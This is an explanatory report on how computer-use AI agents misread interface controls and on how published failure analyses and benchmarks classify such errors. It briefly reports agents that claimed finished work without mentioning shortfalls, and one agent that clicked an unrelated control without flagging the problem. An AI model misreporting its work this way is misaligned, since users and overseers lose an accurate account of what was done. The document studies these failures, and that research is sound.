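# How often computer-use agents act without hesitation on controls they have misread: what published failure analyses show

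## How does a computer-use agent read and operate a control?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by clicking, tapping, typing and scrolling as a person would. It is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Anthropic, OpenAI and others sell such agents.

A computer-use agent works through controls, which are the interface elements a user can operate, such as buttons, menu items, text fields, sliders and icons. Before using a control, the agent has to work out what it is, what it does and what state it is in. Sometimes the agent gets this wrong, and the outcome then depends largely on whether it checks its reading before acting.

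### The loop

The model controls the mouse indirectly, through a program that takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model writes reasoning about what to do next, followed by an action in a fixed format. The program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the process until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a step limit. The full record of a run, called a trajectory, contains each screenshot, the written reasoning and each action. Researchers have to read it to find out why an agent failed.

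*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a test of agents on the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, includes a small worked example. The task is to fill in the June total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet and save. The screenshot shows three June figures above an empty cell. The agent sends commands to click at the coordinates (210, 237), type "200", press Enter and end the task. A grading program then opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed. The click command gives only coordinates and does not mention C5, so if the agent had misjudged the cell's position, it would have selected a different cell and entered 200 there.

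Some agents receive an accessibility tree as well as a picture of the screen. The tree is a structured list of the elements on the screen, which operating systems and browsers maintain mainly so that screen readers can describe them to blind users. It gives each element's role and name, and often its state, such as "button, Archive" or "checkbox, ticked". Web agents may also receive the page's code. If the tree includes a name for an icon that has no visible label, the agent can look it up instead of inferring it from the drawing.

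Most of the strongest agents now work without an accessibility tree. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results of a widely used desktop benchmark, shows that only one agent scoring above 40 percent used the tree, autoglm-os-9b from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. In some programs, the tree or the page code would be little help. Office for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, a single painted area, so software cannot read the spreadsheet grid from the page source. Artificial Analysis gave its agents screenshots and no other information from inside the document.

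Epoch AI's guide to the original version of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, lists the basic actions as click, type, scroll, drag and wait. Many agents can also write code or shell commands. According to *CUA-Universe* (Wang, 2026), agents built around the command line cannot see the state or layout of an interface, while agents built around clicking are slow at jobs that one command would finish. When Artificial Analysis reran its office tasks with code tools in place of the browser, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, at between a third and a half of the cost. An agent that edits a file directly does not have to identify a button, so a score earned partly with code is weaker evidence of how well the agent reads controls.

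Each screenshot in the loop is a still picture, so the screen may change before the agent's click arrives. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) treats this as a separate challenge called streaming interaction. The loop can also make an earlier misreading hard to check. Screenshots take up a lot of the model's input, so developers often keep only the most recent few and leave the earlier steps as text. An agent that misread a switch forty steps ago may then have no screenshot of it left, only its own sentence saying that the switch was on.

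Some set-ups also let the model send several actions in one call. This saves time and money, but the model has to choose the later actions before seeing what the first one did.

### One click, three errors

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to file the landlord's email in a folder named "Flat". The toolbar above the message has a folder icon, which moves the message to a chosen folder, and next to it a box icon, which archives the message. The agent should click the folder icon, centred at (412, 96). The box icon is centred at (444, 96).

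Suppose the agent wrongly writes that the box icon moves messages into folders, and clicks it at (444, 96). The click lands where the agent aimed, but the agent has made a perception error, meaning that it is wrong about what is on the screen, what a control means or what state a control is in. More specifically, the box icon is a misread control, because the agent is wrong about its function.

Suppose the agent correctly writes that it needs the folder icon, but then clicks at (436, 96), which is inside the box instead of on the icon. This is a grounding error, because the agent understood the toolbar but clicked in the wrong place.

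Finally, the agent may make a planning error by deciding that archiving is as good as filing when the user did not want to archive. In this case, it correctly recognises the box as the archive button and clicks it accurately.

All three runs end with the email in the archive and nothing in "Flat". A grader that inspects the folder gives each run zero, and the final state doesn't show whether the agent missed its target or misunderstood. The remedies have little in common, though. Sharper screenshots or more training in pointing would help the agent that missed its target, but not the one that clicked accurately on the wrong icon. That agent needed the icon's name, from an accessibility tree or from the label that appears when the pointer rests on the icon. The agent that archived on purpose had already identified the icon correctly, and needed to read the request more closely.

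*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) also criticizes scoring only the end state, because agents that make typing errors need a different fix from agents that click imprecisely. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge each one, supported by more than 67,000 human annotations. End-state scoring also hides misread controls when the agent later repairs the mistake. Epoch AI explains that the original OSWorld does not score intermediate steps or penalize a model for reaching the target by an unintended route. An agent that clicks the box, notices, and moves the email back therefore scores the same as one that made no mistake.

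Researchers can test grounding on its own by naming a control and checking whether the model's click falls inside it. On one such test, ScreenSpot-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3 percent, according to TechRadar. These scores don't measure how often whole runs fail. A run on the original OSWorld takes about 30 steps. If each step were a ScreenSpot-Pro click and one miss ruined the run, Claude Fable 5 would complete fewer than 2 runs in 100, but Yutori reports that it completes 86 in 100 on OSWorld-Verified. Either everyday controls are much easier to hit than the ones in the test, or agents recover from most of their misses, and probably both.

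There is also some evidence that agents can aim accurately and still misread the screen. Five of the models that Artificial Analysis tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen accounted for between 48 and 100 percent of the points lost by each of the seven models it audited. Most of these errors, however, involved misread values, such as figures in a spreadsheet, rather than misread controls. The results are therefore better evidence of how well current models aim than of whether they correctly identify what a button does.

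### What it means to act decisively

A click command has no field for confidence, so a click at (444, 96) looks the same whether the agent was certain about the box icon or was almost guessing between the box and the folder. To find out whether the agent had doubts, one has to look at what came before the click.

In this report, hesitation means any recorded sign of doubt before an action. The agent may express doubt in its written reasoning, for instance that a box could be either the archive or a folder menu. It may take an exploratory action, a quick and reversible step to learn what a control does, such as hovering over it, opening a menu or reading the help page. It may also ask the user for clarification. An agent acts decisively when it clicks without doing any of these.

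This definition relies on the doubt an agent records, so a trajectory with no recorded doubt does not show that the agent was sure. A model may write a confident sentence about a choice that was nearly even, or write "probably" out of habit before a click it would have made anyway.

The test set-up also limits how an agent can hesitate. The 17 tools in the Artificial Analysis test include clicking, right-clicking, scrolling and waiting, so an agent can open a menu to see what is inside, but it cannot hover over a control or ask the user a question. *OSWORLD 2.0* provides a simulated user, who answers only from the facts that the designers supplied for that task. On the original OSWorld, about 8 percent of the tasks are impossible by design, and Epoch AI notes that the correct response to these is to declare the task infeasible. That response applies to the whole task, so it doesn't help an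 agent that is unsure about one icon. A count of zero questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent did not hesitate if it had no user to ask.

Exploring also uses up part of the agent's step limit. In Yutori's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes 42.9 percent of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1 percent with 50 and 62.9 percent with 100. With only 15 steps, a hover that turns out to be unnecessary could leave the agent too few to finish the task.

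A warning in the agent's final report does not count as hesitation because the agent has already acted, though it would still help the user. Such warnings were rare in the office test. Artificial Analysis found that in 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations.

### The benchmarks and the current scores

Five benchmarks come up again and again in the failure analyses:

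- **OSWorld**, which XLANG Lab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, released in April 2024, sets 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications and checks the final state of the machine.
- **OSWorld-Verified** is the revised version that the same group presented in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).
- **OSWorld 2.0**, from June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours of work for a skilled person.
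- **WebArena** sets 812 tasks, by the count in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, on self-hosted websites such as a shop and a forum.
- **AndroidWorld** tests agents in phone apps on a running Android system.

The best agents of spring 2024 completed about 12 percent of the tasks in OSWorld. By 7 August 2026, the top result on OSWorld-Verified was 90.2 percent, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which also writes code. The best result without code or an accessibility tree was Claude Fable 5's 86.0 percent. Both figures are from Yutori, and each comes from a single run of the benchmark. Comparisons with earlier years are rough because XLANG Lab has kept revising the task instructions.

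OSWorld 2.0 gives agents two scores. Full completion, as Epoch AI defines it, is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, with about 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that pass. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that the best agent at release, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning and several actions per call, reached 20.6 percent full completion and a partial score of 54.8 percent. One misread control near the end of a long task can make the task fail on full completion even when its partial score is nearly perfect.

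Agents have since scored well above that. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3 percent full completion. It also lists the same model at the same effort setting at 31.4 percent, without explaining why, so differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight. The newest figures are partial scores on the offline portion of a later version, OSWorld 2.1, and are not comparable with the 20.6. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives that model, launched in November 2026, 89.3 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2 and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5.

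An agent's success rate affects what a failure analysis can find. An agent that completes 12 percent of its tasks fails 88 runs in every hundred, many of them probably because of basic mistakes. An agent that completes 86 percent fails only 14, and those failures may have different causes. On the longer tasks, *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes the failures of leading agents mainly to losing track of constraints, missing updates, skipping checks and guessing when they could have asked. It says that basic control of the interface is no longer the main problem.

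## How do researchers trace a failure to a misread control rather than a bad plan?

The final state of a failed run does not show whether the agent misread a control, missed its click or planned badly. To tell, researchers have to locate the step in the trajectory where the run went wrong and compare what the agent wrote at that step with what was on the screen. Two studies from the summer of 2026 did this for computer-use agents. Their procedures differ enough that the same run could count as a perception error in one and a planning error in the other.

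### Walking back from the final failure

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) labelled 204 failed runs on OSWorld. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, limited to 50 steps per run, produced 144 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 produced 30 each. Two of six trained members of the research team labelled each run. Their software showed the task, the screenshots with clicks marked, the agent's written reasoning and the accessibility tree in one window.

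The annotators first established what was wrong with the result, then went back through the steps and checked whether each one contained a new mistake or only continued an earlier one. The root-cause step is the earliest step whose mistake made the run fail. For that step, they recorded a category and subtype, the evidence, the action the agent should have taken, and how confident they were.

In one run, the agent had to add a row of monthly sales totals to a LibreOffice Calc spreadsheet and draw a line chart. The finished chart had points but no lines between them. Both annotators traced this to step 21, in the chart type dialog, where the agent reasoned that "Points and Lines" was already selected although the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. The agent continued through the dialog and carried the mistake into later steps. Both annotators gave the error the same perception subtype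 and marked their confidence as high.

This is a misread control because the agent was wrong about which option was selected. The annotators could tell because the agent wrote down what it believed. Without that statement, the same screenshots would also fit an agent that had never considered the chart's subtype, which would be a planning error. A model's written reasoning is not always what drove its action, so even a well-supported label of this kind is partly an inference.

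The published evidence for step 21 does not mention the agent having doubts or trying to check. But the annotators had no field for recording hesitation, so Zhang and colleagues have no count of how often agents acted decisively on a misreading.

The annotators chose among five categories. Three of them, "perception", "grounding and interaction", and "reasoning and control", roughly match perception, grounding and planning errors, though "grounding and interaction" also includes using the wrong kind of click. The fourth covers external failures, which come from the software, the tools or the benchmark. The fifth, "Others", contained only cases in which the agent attempted an impossible task.

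| Category | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 3.5 | All runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 25 | 8 | 3 | 36 | 17.6% |
| Grounding and interaction | 11 | 6 | 8 | 25 | 12.3% |
| Reasoning and control | 76 | 15 | 19 | 110 | 53.9% |
| External | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 6.4% |
| Others (impossible tasks) | 19 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 9.8% |
| Total | 144 | 30 | 30 | 204 | 100% |

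Reasoning and control is the largest failure category for all three models. Perception accounts for 17 percent of Claude's failures, 27 percent of Gemini's and 10 percent of Qwen's, while Qwen has the largest share of grounding errors. But Gemini and Qwen had only 30 runs each, so the difference between Gemini's 8 perception errors and Qwen's 3 could easily be chance. The overall column mostly reflects Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which produced seven in ten of the runs and scores well below the top agents now on OSWorld-Verified.

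A perception error can concern a button or a figure in a spreadsheet, and Zhang and colleagues don't count the two separately, so their total of 36 is not a count of misread controls. In 14 of the 36 errors, the agent saw the content correctly but misunderstood what it meant for the task. In 11 it failed to notice something it needed, and in 8 it misidentified something visible, as in the chart run. The remaining 3 involved things that were not on the screen, or information that the agent attached to the wrong part of it.

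Some misreadings are also classified outside the perception category. Seven runs under reasoning and control have the subtype "outcome misinterpretation", meaning that the agent misread how the software had responded to its action. Counting those as perception errors would raise the total to 43, or 21 percent. There may be more misreadings among the 21 runs in which the agent went for the wrong coordinates or the wrong element. In one of the published grounding cases, the agent went for the wrong toolbar icon. Researchers can tell only from its written reasoning whether its aim was off or it mistook the icon for something else.

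An earlier, anonymous draft of *CUADebug* describes a run that contains both kinds of mistake. The agent was asked to turn some faint slide numbers red in LibreOffice Impress. It meant to select the text of the number, but its single click selected the frame around it. It then applied its formatting and reported success, though the number was still grey. The annotators called this a grounding error, which correctly describes the click. But the agent was also wrong about the state of the screen, because it carried on as if it had selected the text. This misreading is not counted because only the earliest mistake gets a label.

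The percentage of perception errors can also change when the errors themselves don't. The draft had 184 runs in four categories, and its 36 perception errors made up 19.6 percent. The later version added 20 runs on impossible tasks as a fifth category, so the same 36 errors made up 17.6 percent.

### Does the diagnosis repair the run?

If the annotators have found the real cause, telling the agent about it should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 144 failed Claude runs. They replayed each run up to the step before the root cause, and the same model took over from there. The reruns differed in what the model knew about its first attempt:

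- With only a history of its earlier actions, it completed 13.9 percent of the tasks.
- When the prompt also asked it to work out for itself what had gone wrong, it completed 15.3 percent.
- With a diagnosis from an automatic debugger, which could also look up notes on earlier failures, it completed 29.9 percent.
- With the human annotators' diagnosis, it completed 31.9 percent.

Telling the agent what its error was roughly doubled its recovery rate, while asking it to find the error itself made almost no difference. In a second version of the test, the agent continued from step 51 after its failed attempt ran out of steps, and the automatic diagnosis raised recovery from 12.5 to 25.7 percent.

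This is decent evidence that a diagnosis is useful but weaker evidence that it is correct, partly because the reruns with a diagnosis also had other help. After every action, helper programs gave the agent a description of the screen, its visible text and the predicted position of the agent's target. An agent that had misread a dialog could have got the right reading from those helpers. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the test as a comparison of whole packages.

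A successful rerun also does not show that the named cause was the real one. The debugger working without its notes raised recovery to 28.5 percent, almost as much as the human annotators did. Yet on these same runs it named both the step and the subtype that the humans had chosen only 19.4 percent of the time. Diagnoses that people would mostly mark as wrong therefore helped nearly as much as the people's own. *TrajAudit* (2026), which labels failed runs by coding agents, similarly cautions that a successful repair supports the view that the step lay on a path to the failure, but does not prove that it was the only cause.

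More than two thirds of the reruns failed even with the human diagnosis. Many of these runs probably had more than one problem.

### Checking first that the failure was real

In 10 of the 204 runs, the *CUADebug* annotators blamed the benchmark itself because the task or its scoring was ambiguous or wrong. For every run in a July 2026 audit, the auditors first asked whether the benchmark was at fault. They examined 150 public runs scored as failures on five benchmarks, including OSWorld, WebArena, AssistantBench (tasks on the open web) and WorkArena (tasks in ServiceNow's office software). Two AI models judged the runs, two groups of people reviewed 104 of them blind, and the auditors combined the labels.

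They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3 percent, were wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected its work. For example, five correct WebArena answers failed a text comparison, and eight OSWorld solutions took a valid route that the checker did not allow for. The other 7 came from broken tasks. Some sent the agent to dead search engines or CAPTCHAs, and one OSWorld task was impossible on the machine image the benchmark supplied.

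Researchers who skip this check risk blaming the agent for a mistake it did not make, because an annotator looking for the first mistake in a run may well find one even if the agent succeeded. With 150 runs, the 15.3 percent figure is uncertain by several points either way. The auditors looked only at runs scored as failures, so they cannot tell how many runs scored as successes were really failures.

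That left 122 genuine failures, with 5 runs in neither group. The auditors sorted the 122 by the stage at which the agent went wrong:

| Stage | Finer labels, with number of runs | Share of 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | planning loop 20, violation of the task's specification 18, hallucinated feature 5 | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | grounding 9, wrong arguments to a tool 6, lost track of state 2 | 13.9% |
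| Verification and feedback | repeated an action that had no effect 36, stopped too early 8, missed verification 4 | 39.3% |
| None of these stages | 6 | 4.9% |
| Ambiguous | 8 | 6.6% |

The most common of the more specific labels, applied to 29.5 percent of genuine failures, is for an agent that keeps repeating an action when nothing on the screen changes. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results" and the screenshot stayed the same.

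The auditors classified that run as a failure to take in what happened after the click. Annotators following the *CUADebug* procedure would go back to the first click and ask why the agent made it. If the agent believed the button would bring up results it could not see, the first click acted on a misread control, and the other 26 followed from that error. But if the agent knew what the button did, the first click was reasonable to try, and the mistake began with the second. The audit does not establish which explanation is correct. Some of the 36 runs under this label may therefore have begun with a misread control, but the label alone is not enough to determine how many.

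### The chart run under both schemes

The audit has no perception category, which makes a run like the one with the chart hard to classify. At the first stage, the failure was clearly real, because the user asked for a line chart and got no lines. At the second stage, an annotator could say that the agent imagined a selection and file the run under planning, as a hallucinated feature. The agent's action also didn't match its reasoning about the dialog, and the audit's codebook puts such mismatches under execution and grounding. Or the annotator could say that the agent should have looked at the highlighted option before moving on, which is missed verification. I would not rule out any of these readings, and each puts the run in a different row of the table.

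The choice of categories alone can change the shares a lot, even when the agents' mistakes are the same. If *CUADebug* had no perception category either, its 36 perception errors would have to be counted elsewhere. Counting them all as hallucinated features, a type of planning error, would raise planning from 53.9 to 71.6 percent of the 204 runs. Counting them all as grounding errors would raise grounding from 12.3 to 29.9 percent.

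The audit's figures give only a loose limit on how many failures misreadings caused. The labels for hallucinated features, grounding and missed verification together cover 18 runs. If misreadings occurred only in those runs, they caused between 0 and 14.8 percent of the genuine failures. The upper limit is higher if some of the repeated clicks also began with a misreading. The low figure for execution and grounding therefore doesn't show that the agents read their screens well.

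Verification causes the same problem in reverse, because Zhang and colleagues have no category for it. Their reasoning and control category includes 18 runs in which the agent misjudged its progress, 7 in which it misread an outcome and 21 in which it wasted steps on a redundant strategy. Moving those 46 runs to a verification category would cut reasoning and control to 31.4 percent, close to the 35.2 percent that the auditors assign to planning. The match is rough, since not every redundant strategy is a failure to heed feedback, but this difference in categories could explain much of the apparent disagreement about planning.

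### Which mistake counts as the cause?

Annotators also need a rule for runs with several mistakes. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the first failure from which the agent does not recover. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without which the task was still solvable. Under that rule, perception errors caused 36.1 percent of the failures it studied. Who&When, a dataset of failed runs by teams of AI agents, uses the "decisive error", a step that, if corrected, would have let the run succeed.

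These rules count a misread control as a root cause only if the agent fails to correct the mistake. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which had to file the landlord's email, mistakes the archive icon for the folder icon at step 4, then notices and moves the email back at step 6. At step 9 it files the email in the wrong folder because it has forgotten the name the user gave. All of these rules place the root cause at step 9, so the statistics omit the misreading at step 4, even though the agent acted on it, perhaps without hesitation.

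The rules can also identify different failures in the same run. In a Who&When run that Barke and colleagues re-examined, the agents recovered from the marked failure by switching from a web-browsing agent to one that handles files. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file or path.

Sometimes there may be no single correct step to blame for a failure. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and judged the step marked as the cause of failure to be uncertain in 14. In 9 of those, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes, and in 7 the marked step contained no clear error. They also found that several different changes could each repair the same failed task.

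Five of the uncertain cases involved poor coordination between agents. In one, a supervising agent told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. An annotator who must assign the failure to one agent has to choose between the supervisor, for the bad instruction, and the browsing agent, for the bad click. Blaming the supervisor would leave the click out of the label, although the click is the more interesting error for the study of misread controls.

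### How far do labellers agree?

Before discussing their answers, the two annotators on each *CUADebug* run agreed on the top-level category in 94.6 percent of cases, on the exact step in 85.8 percent, and on the subtype in 85.8 percent. These figures are high, but they include agreement by chance. For example, two people who each labeled most runs as planning errors would often agree even if they had not read the runs.

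Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If two labellers agree on a share *p* of the cases, and would agree on a share *e* by chance given how often each uses each label, then kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The audit's two AI judges agreed on 92.7 percent of the verdicts about whether a failure was real, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply about 75 percent agreement by chance, because most of the runs were genuine failures and a judge that always gave that verdict would usually match the other.

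The AI judges' kappa on the causes of failure was only 0.41. Chance agreement, estimated from the shares in the audit's five rows, is about 30 percent, so the judges would have given the same cause for roughly 59 percent of runs. The same estimate for *CUADebug*, using its final category counts, gives chance agreement of 35 percent and a kappa of about 0.92.

The comparison favors *CUADebug*, however, because its annotators could see the automatic debugger's proposal while they worked, and people who see the same suggestion tend to agree more often. In tests, the debugger matched the final human category in 43 to 61 percent of runs. If the proposals shown to annotators were equally unreliable, the annotators can't simply have copied them. But a plausible wrong proposal could still have influenced both annotators in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often people kept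 the proposal.

People with shared training and written definitions tend to agree well. Three annotators labelling 30 runs for Barke and colleagues reached an average pairwise kappa of 0.89. The two people who marked the earliest decisive step in coding runs for *TrajAudit* reached 0.78. The audit's two human groups reached 0.59, though on a set of 104 runs that deliberately included every case on which the AI judges had disagreed. Agreement between a human group and an AI judge was much lower on those runs, at 0.19 to 0.32. The share of wrong verdicts in that set ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 percent, depending on whose labels one used.

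AI judges are currently the weaker method, but they are the only affordable way to label thousands of runs. For *ReCast* (2026), three AI models each named the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, and people had to review 384. The *CUADebug* debugger, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the human annotators' category for 53.5 percent of the Claude runs, compared with the 52.8 percent it would have scored by always answering "reasoning and control."

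The AI judges also need screenshots. When the auditors removed the screenshots, the two judges changed 12 and 13 verdicts and caught far fewer cases in which the checker had wrongly rejected good work. A misread control is especially hard to find in a text-only log because the agent's own account of the screen is wrong.

High agreement shows that annotators can apply a set of categories consistently, but not that another team would have come up with the same categories. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this second question by having Gemini 2.5 Pro build its own taxonomy from the failed Claude runs, starting with no categories. After each run, the model could reuse, add, refine or split a subtype, or merge several. They repeated this with the runs in four random orders.

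No two of the four taxonomies shared a subtype name. The only attempt to cover all 144 runs ended with 40 subtypes and was still adding more. The other three stopped after 47 to 55 runs, so the smaller samples may explain some of the difference, and strict matching by name exaggerates it. When mapped onto the human scheme, each taxonomy recovered 15 to 28 percent of the human subtypes, and all four together recovered about 40 percent. The model found some of the same problems each time but divided them up differently. Researchers probably choose, to some extent, where "perception" ends and "planning" begins, so a share of failures due to misreading means little without the definitions behind it.

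### One cause or several

Suppose ten runs all fail as the chart run did, and in each the agent also finishes without looking at its chart. Annotators who label only the earliest mistake will report 100 percent perception errors and no verification errors. Annotators who label every mistake will report 100 percent of each. Percentages from the second method can add up to far more than 100, so they aren't comparable with percentages from the first. For instance, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) allowed several labels per run in *OSReward* and found reasoning and planning errors in 86 percent of failures.

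Giving each failed run only one label can hide a whole kind of error. For *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), annotators gave one primary label to each of 80 failed runs by GPT-5.4 working through the screen. They attributed 61.3 percent to problems carrying out the workflow and 38.7 percent to problems with navigation and finding controls. If the agent had also failed to check its work, they labeled the run by whichever of those problems accompanied that failure. The chart therefore shows no verification errors, although verification was the largest group in the audit.

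Labeling only one failure per run can leave many mistakes uncounted. Barke and colleagues marked every failure in 44 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, before choosing one critical failure in each. They found 295 failures, so the critical ones made up about 15 percent. The scheme in *Fara-1.5* (2026) also marks every point of failure, and it distinguishes a click that missed its target from an intention to act on something that was not on the screen.

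*ACCORD* (2026) covers agents that call software tools instead of using a screen. Its AI annotator lists each distinct cause of a failure, then names as primary the one that best fits the phrase "if you could only fix one root cause". For misread controls, the full lists would show how many failed runs included one, and the primary labels would show how many failed mainly because of one. Neither would count runs in which an agent misread a control, corrected the mistake and succeeded, because the annotator lists causes only for failed runs.

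## How much of desktop failure comes from misreading the interface?

Published analyses from 2024 attribute more than three quarters of desktop agents' failures to misreading the interface, while those from 2026 call it a minor cause. Part of this decline comes from differences in what the studies counted. Most of them also group missed clicks with misread controls, so their figures don't show how many failures came from misread controls alone.

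### Missed clicks in 2024

The best-known figure comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in the paper that introduced the OSWorld benchmark. They examined 550 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision model, and found inaccurate mouse clicks, the most common error, in more than 75 percent of them. They give no percentages for the other errors and don't define how far off a click had to be to count as inaccurate.

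The 75 percent covers every failed run that contained a bad click, whether or not the click caused the failure, so the share of failures caused by bad clicks could be much lower. If an agent makes 14 clicks in a run and misses one time in ten, about 77 percent of its runs will contain at least one miss (1 − 0.9¹⁴), and some of those runs will succeed anyway. Xie and colleagues report no matching figure for successful runs, so we can't tell how much more common misses were in the failures.

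The missed clicks probably still hurt the agents' performance. Agents wrote detailed, accurate plans in their code comments and then clicked the wrong coordinates. Some missed, adjusted and missed again, which used up much of their 15-step limit. Others accidentally clicked something else, such as an icon that opened an unrelated program, and couldn't get back.

But better aim alone would not have prevented most failures. In a setup called Set-of-Marks, a program draws a numbered box around each control, and the agent picks a number instead of giving coordinates. The agent also receives each element's name and text. GPT-4V completed 11.8 percent of the tasks this way, compared with 5.3 percent from plain screenshots, but it still failed about 88 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aim, because the boxes clutter crowded screens such as spreadsheets, and some tasks need a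 precise point inside an element. The names may also have helped the agent read the screen, so better aim may not explain the whole gain.

Another experiment suggests that reading the layout was a separate problem. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which the agent did fairly well, then moved its windows, shrank them or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. Performance fell by roughly 60 to 80 percent, even though the agent still had its numbered boxes.

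Some of the errors attributed to poor grounding are misreadings under the definitions in the first section. Claude 3 Opus mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C. It also treated double-clicking as a way to select a file, when it actually opens the file. In both cases, the agent could have hit its intended target exactly and still done the wrong thing.

Other agents didn't know the software. One had to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP, an image editor, but didn't know which menu held the setting, so it tried things at random until it ran out of steps. This is close to the opposite of acting decisively on a misread control, since the agent kept exploring and never narrowed the search.

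### Loops in 2025

By mid-2025, some agents divided the work between models, which makes it easier to tell a misplaced click from a bad plan. In GTA1, OpenAI's o3 model proposes several next steps and chooses one, and a much smaller model turns that step into screen coordinates. The agent completed 45.2 percent of OSWorld's tasks with a limit of 100 steps, according to *GTA1* (2025).

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) analysed GTA1's runs on 39 of the tasks to find out why such agents are so slow. In 23 percent of GTA1's failures, o3 gave the right instruction but the smaller model kept returning the wrong coordinates. One instruction was to click the blue "Open" button in Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The agent was still trying to open the folder when it reached step 100.

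The 23 percent figure covers only repeated misses, not all failures caused by poor grounding. It leaves out runs in which a single stray click did lasting damage, and runs in which o3 misread the screen and asked for the wrong control. The sample is also small. If GTA1 failed these 39 tasks about as often as it fails the whole benchmark, it had around 21 failures, and 23 percent of them is about five runs.

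In a longer example, the task was to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. According to Abhyankar and colleagues, the planner correctly called for clicking the list of search engines in the settings and scrolling to Bing, but the coordinates kept landing near the tab bar. One loop lasted from step 23 to step 41, took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. The whole run had 10 loops and wasted 72 of its 100 steps. A person needs about six actions for an average Chrome task in the benchmark.

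During this loop, the planner wrote several times that the page was "still showing the same engines". Some of these clicks would count as hesitant under the definition in the first section, because the agent had recorded that something was wrong. But it still gave much the same instruction for 18 steps, so counting written doubts would make this agent look more careful than it was.

Abhyankar and colleagues also looked at all the failed runs of more than 50 steps, and concluded that loops caused by grounding errors used up 66 percent of the steps. They counted two consecutive steps as part of a loop if at least two of the following held:

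- The planner wrote similar text.
- The action had similar text.
- The clicks were within 50 pixels of each other.
- The screenshots were nearly identical.

None of these conditions tests whether the click missed. An agent that mistook a dead label for a button and clicked it accurately ten times would meet all four, and an agent slowly scrolling through a long list could too. In their conference slides, Abhyankar and colleagues describe the same steps only as "wasted on looping", which fits the method better. The 66 percent is good evidence that long failures consist mostly of repetition, but weaker evidence that aim was the reason.

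The agent escaped 54 percent of its loops, abandoned its approach in 37 percent, and reached the step limit in 9 percent. When a planner abandons a correct idea because the clicks keep missing, a grounding error has led to a planning error, and an annotator who saw only the later steps might well blame the plan.

Another error study from 2025 separates missing knowledge of the software from imprecise clicking. It covers agents trained on recordings of people doing desktop work, and it gives examples without counts. Missing knowledge caused one agent to fail to fill in a table with the spreadsheet function VLOOKUP, and another to edit blank cells one at a time instead of filling them all at once. Imprecise clicking caused errors in a task that required turning the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. Agents had to drag across that single character, but they often selected others as well.

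The two kinds of error also combine. These agents sometimes inserted text one character away from the right place (a grounding error) and then judged the action correct (a perception error), which stopped them from fixing the mistake.

One of the study's published runs comes closer to a misread control. The agent had to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It reached the right page, but Chrome shows the button for loading a folder only after the user turns on developer mode. The agent decided that a link to the Chrome Web Store "would likely provide access" to the function, and clicked it. Its next click led to a sign-in page, where it identified the mistake and went back.

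The agent expressed doubt in writing and listed other options, but it still based its choice on a guess about where the link led. The run succeeded, so a failure analysis would leave it out.

Pointing accurately at controls was not enough to complete tasks in 2025 either. On one test of pointing at desktop controls, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 46.5 percent, and a smaller model trained on the recorded desktop work scored 45.7 percent. On OSWorld-Verified, the smaller model completed 23 percent of the tasks and Alibaba's completed 4 percent. The difference must come mostly from something other than pointing. It could be knowledge of the software, reading the state of the screen, or planning, but the scores don't show which.

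### Longer tasks in 2026

By 2026, the best agents completed most of the original OSWorld tasks. The tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* typically take a skilled person about 48 times as long, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps on the original benchmark. New messages can also arrive partway through a task and change what the agent should do.

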